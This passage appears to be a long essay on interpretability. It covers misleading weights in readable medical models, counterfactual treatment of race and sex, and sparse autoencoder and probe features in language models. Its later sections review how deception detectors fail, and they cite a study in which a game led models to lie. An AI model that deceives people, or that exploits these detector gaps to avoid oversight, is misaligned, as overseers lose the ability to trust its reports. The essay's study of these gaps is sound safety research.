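But doctors caught the asthma rule because it had the wrong sign. If intensive care had worked less well, reducing deaths among asthma patients only from 20% to 12%, the records would show asthma multiplying the odds of death by about 1.23. Doctors expect asthma to raise the risk, so they would have little reason to suspect that the figure without intensive care was 2.25. A hospital that relied on the model would still send home some patients who needed to be admitted.

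So a readable model helps people find errors that conflict with what they already know. It helps much less when the error is in the size of a feature's effect, or when people don't know what effect to expect. A loan officer has nothing like the doctor's knowledge of asthma with which to judge how much an address change should affect the prediction.

Another objection is that the problem has little to do with machine learning. A hospital manager could conclude from a table of death rates alone that asthma patients with pneumonia were safe to send home. McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) make a broader point in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?*, a reply to an article about the technology's dangers in medicine. They accept that the concerns may be appropriate, but argue that they are not specific to machine learning.

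### Subtracting the weight of the lorry

In each medical case, the problem lay in how a feature or label related to what people wanted to know. But explanations of readable models can mislead even when every column is a perfect measurement, as a small example from Haufe and colleagues shows, given here with one sign changed.

Let $z$ and $d$ be independent quantities, and suppose that a model has to predict $y = z$ from two features:

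$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The formula $x_1 - x_2$ always gives the right answer. It gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, the same size as the weight of $x_1$. But $x_2$ equals $d$, which is independent of the target $y$, so $x_2$ on its own carries no information about $y$. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. It improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

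A weighbridge works this way. It weighs a loaded lorry, and the operator subtracts the weight of the empty lorry to get the weight of the cargo. Suppose that heavy lorries carry no more cargo on average than light ones. The average lorry weighs 10 tonnes empty and 18 loaded, and the one on the bridge weighs 12 empty and 20 loaded, so its cargo is an average 8 tonnes. With the one-line formula for feature attribution, the shares are

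$$1 \times (20 - 18) = +2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 \times (12 - 10) = -2$$

A reader who did not know how weighbridges work might conclude that heavy lorries tend to carry less, even though both scales are accurate, both features mean exactly what their names suggest, and the formula contains only one subtraction.

The one-line formula assumes independent features, but a lorry that is heavier when empty is also heavier when loaded. One could instead use the known feature to guess the unknown one. Suppose cargo and empty weight are normally distributed with equal variance. If we learn the loaded weight first, our best guess of the cargo rises from 8 tonnes to 9, and learning the empty weight then brings it back to 8. If we learn the empty weight first, the guess stays at 8 throughout. Averaging the two orders gives +0.5 for the loaded weight and −0.5 for the empty weight, so the misleading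 share is smaller but still present.

With noisier data, the weight of a suppressor can be larger than that of the feature it corrects. Haufe and colleagues give an example in which only the first feature is related to the label, and both contain random errors that are correlated with each other. If the errors have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, the best linear model has

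$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With $c$ = 0.8, $s_1$ = 2 and $s_2$ = 0.5, the uninformative feature gets a weight 3.2 times as large as the informative one, with the opposite sign. Part of the difference in size comes from the units, because a feature that varies little needs a large weight to have much effect. But a reader who ranks features by weight size would still put the uninformative one first.

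Common tests of explanations do not catch the problem. Many delete a feature and check whether the model gets worse, on the assumption that it will if the feature is important. Without the empty weight, the weighbridge cannot determine how much of the 20 tonnes is cargo, so the test would rate the empty weight as important. In a sense it is, because the calculation needs it. Haufe and colleagues argue that the example casts doubt on what people mean when they say that a model "uses" a feature, since the cargo weight is statistically unrelated to the empty weight.

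A supporter of the modest position can reasonably reply that the explanation was accurate, since the formula does subtract the second feature from the first, and that the reader mistook a weight in the formula for a statement about which lorries carry more. Anyone who knows that the loaded weight includes the lorry will understand the formula at once. I would add that this knowledge is about how the two features relate, so it can't be learned by studying either column alone.

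One remedy is to report each feature's relationship with the label next to its weight:

| Feature | Weight in the formula | Expected rise in cargo when the feature alone is one tonne higher |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded weight | +1 | 0.5 tonnes |
| Empty weight | −1 | 0 tonnes |

The reader can see from the zero that the empty weight is there to correct the other feature. Methods based on a similar idea reject suppressors in both of Haufe and colleagues' examples, but they either do not apply to non-linear models or have performed less well on non-linear data. They also would not have helped with the stroke model, because sinusitis really was related to the diagnosis of stroke. A column like the one on the right would have confirmed that it belonged in the model.

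Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a simple model has no unambiguous interpretation unless people know the distribution of its training data. They acknowledge that a model with few features has fewer relationships to investigate.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

These examples show that being able to read a model is not enough to understand how its features relate to the world. They give almost no indication of how often readable models mislead people, because a logistic regression whose features all meant what they seemed to mean would have been less interesting to write about. Mullainathan and Obermeyer wrote about the stroke regression because its predictors were strange, and the asthma rule became famous because it could have killed people. Haufe and colleagues built their examples to fail.

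The study of laboratory tests is the least affected by this, because Agniel and colleagues included every numerical test that doctors at the two hospitals had ordered for at least 1,000 patients in the year, except tests related to HIV, which they excluded for privacy. But their 68% is the share of tests whose timing predicted better than their result. It does not measure how many explanations would mislead a doctor, who may already know what a blood test at 4 am implies.

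The cases also don't compare readable models with opaque ones. To test this directly, researchers could train one of each on the same hospital records, with similar accuracy, and give doctors explanations of both. They would plant some faults, such as a feature that mostly reflects how often people see a doctor, then count how many faults the doctors found and how many false conclusions they drew about patients. The faults would need to include some that look plausible as well as ones with the wrong sign, or the readable model would have an unfair advantage.

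Until somebody does this, it seems reasonable to expect the problem to be worse where people decide what gets measured and who gets treated. Medical records are an extreme case, since nearly every entry depends on a patient seeking help and a doctor responding. A bank's record of missed payments depends less on anyone's judgement, though lenders differ in when they report them. Suppressors can occur in any data, including data from instruments. A hospital could validate its measurements of age and blood pressure and still mislead its doctors about age if it didn't tell them that the model uses age to correct blood pressure.

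## Can race or sex be treated as an input like any other?

People disagree about what race and sex are, whereas doctors agree about what blood pressure is, even when an explanation leads them to misjudge its role in a model. Some people think a person's race consists of ancestry and appearance, while others think it also includes how a society treats people with that ancestry and appearance. Anyone who explains how much race or sex counted in a decision has to take a side in this dispute, and many take one without noticing.

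### Flipping one entry

Explanation software treats a column for sex as a switch. To produce a counterfactual explanation, it changes the entry from female to male, leaves the other entries alone and runs the model again. If $f$ is the model and $v$ stands for all the other entries, it computes

$$f(\text{male}, v) - f(\text{female}, v)$$

Feature attribution for a linear model uses the same difference. If changing the sex entry from female to male adds 10 points and half of the applicants are women, the one-line formula attributes +5 points to sex for each man and −5 for each woman.

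US courts use a similar test for discrimination at work. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test as changing "one thing at a time". An employer had fired a man for being gay. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) recounts the majority's reasoning that a woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so the employer had discriminated by sex. The dissenting judges replied that a woman attracted to women would have lost it too. Both sides changed the man's sex, but the majority held his attraction to men fixed, while the dissent held his attraction to the same sex fixed.

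The same choice can hide in the design of a table. Imagine a model that recommends firing anyone in a same-sex relationship. Engineers could give it either of two second columns:

| Second column | His entry | After changing only his sex | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's sex | Male | A woman with a male partner | Keep |
| Same-sex relationship | Yes | A woman with a female partner | Fire |

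Both versions of the model give the same output for each real employee. But according to the first explanation, his sex was decisive, and according to the second, it made no difference.

### Is choosing mathematics separate from being a man?

The best-known objection to the switch is in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), which discusses a standard example from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this with one arrow from sex to admission and another through choice of department. He treats the direct arrow as intentional discrimination, which researchers can measure by holding the department fixed.

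Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments. Mathematics accepts 60% of its applicants and English 20%, regardless of sex. Eighty of the men and 30 of the women choose mathematics, so the university accepts 52 men and 32 women. Software can test whether sex affected a woman's rejection from English by changing her recorded sex and keeping her department the same. Her chance would still have been 20%, so by this test her sex had no effect.

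That conclusion relies on *modularity*, the assumption that one can change one part of a causal system and leave the rest as it was. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works this way. In their view, being a woman in such a society partly consists in people expecting her to prefer the humanities, and mathematics is "a male-y thing". They therefore call the relation between department and sex *constitutive*. The department is part of what makes up her sex rather than a separate effect of it, much as hydrogen atoms are part of what makes up water.

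They accept that anyone can alter one person's record. A researcher can also describe a Catholic who never attends Mass, but Mass remains a Catholic practice, so the description does not separate Mass from Catholicism. Likewise, changing a woman's record to a man's while keeping the department the same produces a man who has made a choice people expect of women, and an admissions officer may see his application differently for that reason. The two applicants chose the same department, but they differ in whether people expect that choice from someone of their sex.

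If the department is allowed to vary with sex, the answer changes:

| What varies with sex | Chance for a woman | Chance for a man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else (both apply to English) | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Department, in the usual proportions for each sex | 32% | 52% | 20 points |

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think people first need an account of what makes up the category, and then a moral argument about which ways of acting on it are wrong, so they would not simply replace the 0 with the 20. In this example, one might ask why the university provides so few places in the subject that most women choose.

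In their main argument, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting people for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be like sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be much more like sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the way society treats people in a category is part of the category. This does not quite follow, since a trait can matter because of its effects without those effects being part of it, just as smoking matters largely because it causes cancer, though cancer is not part of smoking.

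Another objection is that if neighbourhood and university partly make up a person's race, people could apparently change race by moving house. Mossé and colleagues answer that a feature can help determine a person's category even if changing that feature alone isn't enough to change the category.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* applies this kind of objection to explanations directly. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that social categories often may not allow the kind of change that a counterfactual requires. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues instead that they allow several. Researchers can compare people who differ only in the category, as in the first row of the table, or let associated traits vary with it, as in the second. With $q_m(v)$ and $q_f(v)$ for the proportions of men and women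 who have the other entries $v$, the second comparison is

$$\sum_v f(\text{male}, v)\,q_m(v) - \sum_v f(\text{female}, v)\,q_f(v)$$

Whether researchers hold other traits fixed can change what they find. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The voters showed no detectable preference when all other traits were equal, but they did show one when the traits varied as they typically do between groups. Researchers can also hold only some traits fixed. In some studies of health care, they compare Black and white patients with the same medical needs but let income differ, because they consider need a fair reason for different treatment and income an unfair one.

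Leavitt's approach requires that descent, or something else separate from the associated traits, determine who belongs to the category. A Black arrestee from a rich white neighbourhood is then unusual, but the description still makes sense. If that is right, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go too far in rejecting the all-else-equal comparison, but they are right that the data cannot determine which comparison to make. The woman who applied to English should at least be told that the zero comes from comparing her with a man who also applied to English.

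### Explaining the effect of a name

Causal modellers' strongest reply is to ask about something that people can change. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that they changed a signal of race, not anyone's race. They set the signal to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race.

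They chose the names using birth certificates and a survey of which race people associated with each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not tend to identify them as Black names, even though the birth records showed that they were.

Weinberger compares this with authenticity in art. A researcher cannot turn a forgery into an original to see how its price changes, but can tell buyers that an original is a forgery and see what they offer. The value of authenticity depends on social convention, yet a painting's authenticity is distinct from its label. Similarly, race can be a social construct without being identical to the names, clothes and addresses that people use to recognise it.

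An engineer can run the same test on software that screens job applications. The explanation might read, "With a name that most people take to be white, this application would have scored eight points higher." This claim describes a specific change, and anyone with access to the software can check it. It requires evidence about how people read names, but not a complete theory of race.

Even so, a name conveys more than race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), cites studies in which Black-sounding names also prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records. In another study, people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. So the eight points might reflect assumptions about class as well as race. Weinberger accepts that changing a signal cannot separate race from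 class.

Different signals may also have different effects. Mossé and colleagues give the example of changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé, or "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. If one change lowers the applicant's score by eight points and the other lowers it by fifteen, there is no single number for the effect of race. Reporting each change separately would be more accurate.

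The narrower question leaves out how the applicant got the rest of his résumé. If a school kept him out of advanced classes because he was Black, the test holds his weaker qualifications fixed and does not count the loss. A similar problem arises in a study that found prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when the charges, the number of prior arrests and other details matched. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this shows fair treatment only if prosecutors ought to treat equal numbers of arrests equally, even though Black people face a higher risk of arrest. Whether they ought to is a moral question that the similar rates do not settle.

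In some settings, nobody can isolate a signal. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, partly because he smiled so much. This doesn't settle whether Clinton's sex hurt her, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Weinberger notes that if researchers adjusted every gesture that people read differently in men and women, it would be hard to say what they were holding fixed. A résumé avoids most of this problem because it contains so little information.

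### Deleting the column

Engineers can avoid flipping the entry by removing the column, but the model may get much the same information from other inputs. In the university example, a model that sees only the department would still give men an average chance of admission of 52% and women 32%. Someone who guessed that every mathematics applicant was a man and every English applicant a woman would be right 75% of the time. The health-cost algorithm also excluded race but still understated Black patients' needs.

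*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) describes a way to look for features that carry such information. Researchers train a second model to predict a person's gender from the remaining columns. For a woman whom the first model rejected, they search for changes to her entries that would get her accepted, then check whether the same changes switch the second model's prediction to "male". The features most closely associated with this switch count as *proxy features* for gender. The method can reveal that advice on how to get accepted amounts to having a record more like a man's.

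But it identifies proxies by their connection with a recorded gender, so what counts as a proxy depends on what that record means. The word "proxy" also assumes that the feature and the category are different things. If neighbourhood is separate from race, a lender that uses it may be using a proxy for race. On the constitutive view, neighbourhood is part of what constitutes race, so the lender is acting partly on race itself. Both sides would find the same correlation in the lender's data, and they could not determine which description is right by collecting more.

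Many organisations also have no record of race to compare their features with. Analysts of consumer lending often estimate it from surnames and addresses. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commonly used surname tables still combine Asian people and Pacific Islanders, as federal standards did before 1997. Estimating race this way also makes it harder to test whether postal code is a proxy for race, because using the address in the estimate creates part of the relationship between them.

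### Who fills in the box

People can operationalize race by asking the person, consulting an official record or having an observer decide. Ouyang and colleagues linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to what they or someone in their household had told the Census Bureau. The health records of 19.3% had no entry for race or ethnicity. Among patients with an entry in both sources, 8.0% had a different one in each. The group also compared the Census Bureau's own sources with each other, and cites an earlier study of criminal justice records, in which staff often decide what to enter:

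| Sources compared | Share of people with different entries |
|---|---|
| A Census Bureau survey from 2019–2022 and the 2020 census | 5.1% |
| Two or more of the 2000, 2010 and 2020 censuses | 7.2% |
| Primary care records and Census Bureau data | 8.0% |
| State prison records and Census Bureau data | 10% |
| Court records and Census Bureau data | 17% |

The averages hide large differences between groups. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* describes a US health survey in which observers agreed with the self-reported race of 98% of White respondents and 96% of Black respondents, but only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. A race column can therefore be fairly reliable for most people in a table but nearly useless for some.

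Better forms would remove some of the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues found about 125,000 patients with more than one race in the census data but only one in their health record. Of these, 86% attended large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients, probably because their systems did not let people choose two races.

Other disagreements arise because people sometimes change how they identify, and because observers respond to more than physical features. In one experiment that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people were more likely to classify someone as white if the person wore high-status clothes. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) cites work showing that such judgements can widen measured racial gaps in wealth. If officials record a rich person as white and a poor person of similar appearance as Black, their records will show a racial difference in wealth that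 the officials partly created.

A model trained to predict diabetes could give race a very different weight depending on which record of race its engineers used. In the health records, 13.7% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had type 2 diabetes, 1.4 percentage points more than among White patients. When Ouyang and colleagues used the Census Bureau's entries for race instead, which also covered patients whose health records didn't list a race, the figure was 17.0% and the gap was 5.5 points.

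Researchers could check for a missing diabetes diagnosis by looking at blood tests. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that any source provides a comparable standard for race, and decline to call the census entries correct. The best source depends on the question. Someone investigating whether a receptionist treated patients differently needs to know what race the receptionist thought they were. Someone studying how a community fares would usually do better to ask its members their race. An engineer explaining what a model did has to report the entry the model received, even if the patient would say it is wrong.

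## Do features found inside neural networks have clearer meanings?

A language model takes in text rather than a table with columns for race or other attributes. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words and pieces of words. A list of how much each token counted often explains little, because a word like "moved" can mean "changed homes" in a tenant's letter and "touched emotionally" in a film review. Researchers therefore often explain these models through *internal features*, which are patterns in a network's activations that they isolate and name. For example, they might explain an answer by saying that a feature named "deception" was active.

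An internal feature starts out as a list of numbers, and somebody has to work out afterwards what it measures. A column in a credit file at least has a written counting rule. Internal features do seem to avoid the trouble with address changes, since they come from the model's own processing and not from a clerk's form.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces an *activation*, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Researchers treat this list as an arrow, $h$, and look for directions in which the arrow's length is informative.

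A *linear probe* is a direction for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. To build one for deception, a researcher would:

1. Collect passages and have people mark the deceptive ones.
2. Run the model on each passage and save the activation at one layer.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict the marks from the saved activations.

The result is a formula like the stroke model's, with the numbers in the activation as its features. Its weights, one for each number, form the direction the probe has learned. If the probe does well on new passages, information about deception is available at that layer, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

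A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that looks for directions without a list of concepts. Its designers assume that each activation is roughly the sum of a few directions from a much larger stock, called a dictionary. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, gives each direction a strength and sets most of the strengths to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

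$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature fires on this token. In the standard version that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

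Suppose an activation has only two entries, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. The strengths add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so training favours the single feature. Without the third direction in the dictionary, researchers would have found two features in the same activation, perhaps with different names.

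A person or another language model names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing a short description. Researchers often grade the description by asking a language model to use it to predict whether the feature activates on other passages.

### What the strongest examples hide

The name is a measurement claim, because a reader who learns that the "deception" feature fired will infer something about the passage. Imagine that a researcher checks such a feature on 10,000 passages, of which 1,000 are deceptive:

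| | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 400 | 600 |
| Feature is silent | 600 | 8,400 |

Of the 20 passages on which the feature fires most strongly, 19 are deceptive. Someone who named it from those 20 would think it had a *precision* of 95%, meaning that 95% of the passages on which it fires are deceptive. Over all 1,000 firings, its precision is 40%, and its *recall*, the share of deceptive passages on which it fires, is also 40%. If the researcher counted only the 20 strongest firings, precision would rise to 95% but recall would fall to 1.9%.

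The feature is still informative, since a passage on which it fires is four times as likely to be deceptive as an average one. But its precision depends on how common deceptive passages are. In a collection of 100,000 with the same 1,000 deceptive ones, a feature with the same error rates would fire on 400 deceptive passages and 6,600 others, and its precision would fall to 5.7%. We could then be much less confident that a passage on which it fires is deceptive, even though the network would be the same.

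*The Secret Agenda* (2025) found something similar with real features. In a game that led models to lie, features with automatically generated labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate in most of the deceptive examples, but one labeled as being about secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

### Why the S feature missed "short"

Deception is hard to define, so a feature for it might miss examples because people disagree about what counts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, avoided this problem by studying the first letter of a word. They used sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", and scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But it did not activate on the word "short", which the model could spell.

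A feature for the word "short" had taken over the information about the word's first letter. When the researchers deleted this feature, the model became much worse at naming the letter. Deleting the feature had no significant effect if they first removed the part of it that pointed in the "starts with S" direction.

They call this *absorption*, and it results from the training penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, and suppose the word "short" produces the activation $s + t$. Rebuilding this activation with two separate features takes a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature along $s + t$ rebuilds it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty is therefore lower if the general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is active.

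Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested. They also found *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature becomes several narrower ones, such as separate features for words that begin with an uppercase L and a lowercase l. Splitting does less harm, because researchers can usually find the parts and add them together. Absorption leaves gaps that can't be guessed from the feature's name. A "deception" feature might fail to activate on insurance fraud because a fraud feature had absorbed that case, and an auditor who relied on the deception feature would think the passage was honest.

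Training on more data does not necessarily help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one setup with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, measured absorption was 2.6% with a training budget of 5 million and 12% with a budget of 500 million. The score for automatic descriptions also rose slightly, from 0.852 to 0.866, so anyone who chose between the two autoencoders by that score would have picked the one with more absorption.

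### Training the autoencoder again

An autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. If its features were the natural units of the model's processing, two autoencoders with different seeds should find the same ones. Researchers compare the directions of two features by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features across seeds, requiring a similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds for the small model, about 35% of features appeared in only one autoencoder. Some of these had excellent descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description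 scored 0.865, although the closest match in another autoencoder was quite different. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature would reappear.

Other results are more encouraging. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features with a suitable autoencoder design. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their random seed on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30%, because the models, dictionary sizes and measures differ. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less.

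The average also doesn't show that most of the GPT-2 features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features mattered less to the model's next-token predictions, which got only slightly worse even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

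Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activations in every run. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field using different axes, one with north and east and the other with north-east and north-west. Both maps would cover the same field, but a name for one surveyor's axis would not apply to either axis on the other's map. Describing the whole group of features in such a region would be safer than naming each one.

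*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changes to training can also make features more repeatable. Agreement between seeds is evidence of reliability, but a feature that appears with every seed can still be mislabeled.

### One name for 101 features

A name should also distinguish a feature from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had named by hand in two small language models. The experts used only 235 different names, and 82.1% of the features shared a name with at least one other. The name "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers. According to the experts' notes, some of these fired in algebra, others in several languages, and others helped to predict words such as "are".

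A shared name can still be true of every feature that has it, just as many thermometers all measure temperature, but it misleads when the features behave differently. If one "deception" feature fires on fraud and another on actors playing villains, the name leaves out what an auditor most needs to know. The usual grading does not detect this, because a vague description can predict quite well when each feature fires. McCann proposes testing whether a description can distinguish two similar features, using passages where one fires and the other does not. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, which is chance.

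The language models that write and grade these names need checking too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) discusses research in which language models that judged text used a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in their instructions, and confused separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. A model that interprets deception in an unusual way could give a feature the wrong name, and a similar model could then give that name a high score.

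### Changing a feature to see what happens

The most direct test of a name is to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the name suggests. A researcher can replace the strength $z_i$ with a new value $z_i'$:

$$h' = h + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

Starting the edit from the original activation $h$ keeps the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that starting from the rebuilt version would mix the edit's effect with the damage from rebuilding. They also recommend comparing the edit with other changes of the same size and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour.

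Barez and colleagues suggest three questions for such experiments. For the deception feature, we would ask whether the model stops deceiving when the feature is turned off, whether turning on the feature alone makes the model deceive, and whether its other behaviour stays the same. Some features do reasonably well on such tests. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how language models describe abstract concepts, researchers strengthened one feature linked to the senses and another linked to inner states. In each case, the properties the model listed shifted substantially towards the expected category, while the other categories declined or barely changed.

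A successful edit can still be misleading about how a model normally produces its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two parts. The first varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, while the second could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing the direction passed a signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer, by a route the model did not use on its own.

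An edit that has no effect can mislead as well, because another part of the network may take over. Under the strict definition in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds and the network can no longer add without it. A part that the network uses would fail this test if it had a backup. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, in which silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its song, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

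Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the tests themselves. They trained ordinary autoencoders, along with others in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to where they started:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions predict when features fire | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A few features pick out a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
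| Editing features has a precise, intended effect | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that the ordinary features are meaningful, though it does not show that they are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the directions, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth found 43%. All four mainly found the most common directions, so features for rare things, which may include deception, are among the most likely to be missing.

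### Deception in a new setting

Probes can also have the naming problem, even though people choose the concept, because a probe learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of training passages. In *Rift* (2026), every request for a lie used the same role-play template ("Let's play a fiction game"), while the honest requests were short, direct questions. The researchers acknowledge that their probe may have learned to recognise the template.

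A probe of this kind can do very well on passages like its training data but fail on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) measured how often probes rated a dishonest answer above an honest one, where 0.5 is chance. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one of them scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, so it got the order wrong about 72% of the time. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) also notes that near-perfect probes can fall below chance on other data.

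Part of the trouble is that researchers mean different things by deception. An actor who says "I am the king" says something false without deceiving anyone, and a seller can deceive a buyer with carefully chosen truths. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers have presented some probes as deception detectors when they had, in effect, trained them to detect lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that there are different kinds of deception. The choice of instructions for producing honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well their probes worked. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

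Broader training data can fix some of these failures. A probe trained on all of the truthfulness study's kinds of data together did well on each of them, so a more general direction exists, at least for those kinds. But finding it required examples of each kind, and a company watching for a new form of deception would not have them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features with ordinary activations as inputs for detecting deception and found no clear improvement.

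### Choosing the concepts in advance

Another approach is to make the model base its predictions on concepts that people have already named. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed *concept bottleneck models* in 2020. For example, one network scores a knee X-ray for concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A second model, which can be a short linear formula, predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor can read the scores, correct one that looks wrong and see how the prediction changes.

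The scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the network scores bone spurs from 0 to 1, and a doctor reads anything above 0.5 as a yes. All patients with spurs get either 0.7 or 0.9, and every yes is correct. But the network gives 0.9 only to those who also have damaged cartilage, which is not on the list of concepts. If the formula multiplies the score by 20, these patients get 4 extra points, which the explanation attributes to bone spurs.

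Leakage is a particular risk when engineers train both parts together, because the network can then encode additional useful information in the scores to improve the final prediction. Testing whether the yes-or-no answers are right would not reveal the leakage. Engineers can stop it by rounding every score to 0 or 1, but this may make the predictions worse. They could also add damaged cartilage to the list, if they knew it was missing.

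When a doctor corrects a score of 0.7 to 1, the formula adds 6 points. Part of that increase reflects cartilage damage that the patient may not have.

### Measuring society by the distance between texts

Social scientists have used distances between a language model's embeddings to measure novelty, creativity and bias. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model produces for a word or document, so that similar texts get similar lists. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these researchers name a distance after a social concept without enough evidence that it measures that concept.

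Suppose that an embedding had one number for a paper's ideas and another for its topic and vocabulary. The squared distance between a new paper and an older one would be

$$(\text{difference in ideas})^2 + (\text{difference in vocabulary})^2$$

A paper with a new idea in familiar language might differ by 3 in ideas and 1 in vocabulary, while a paper with an old idea in new jargon might differ by 1 in ideas and 3 in vocabulary. Both have a squared distance of 10, so they would look equally novel.

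Real embeddings do not separate ideas from vocabulary. Li and colleagues give a mathematical argument based on the surveyors' problem. If the hidden factors behind a collection of texts are independent and follow the same bell curve, rotating the axes leaves the probability of every text unchanged. Training on the texts alone therefore cannot identify which axis is "ideas" and which is a mixture of ideas and vocabulary. These assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly for real texts, so the argument shows that a clean measure is not guaranteed, but it does not rule one out.

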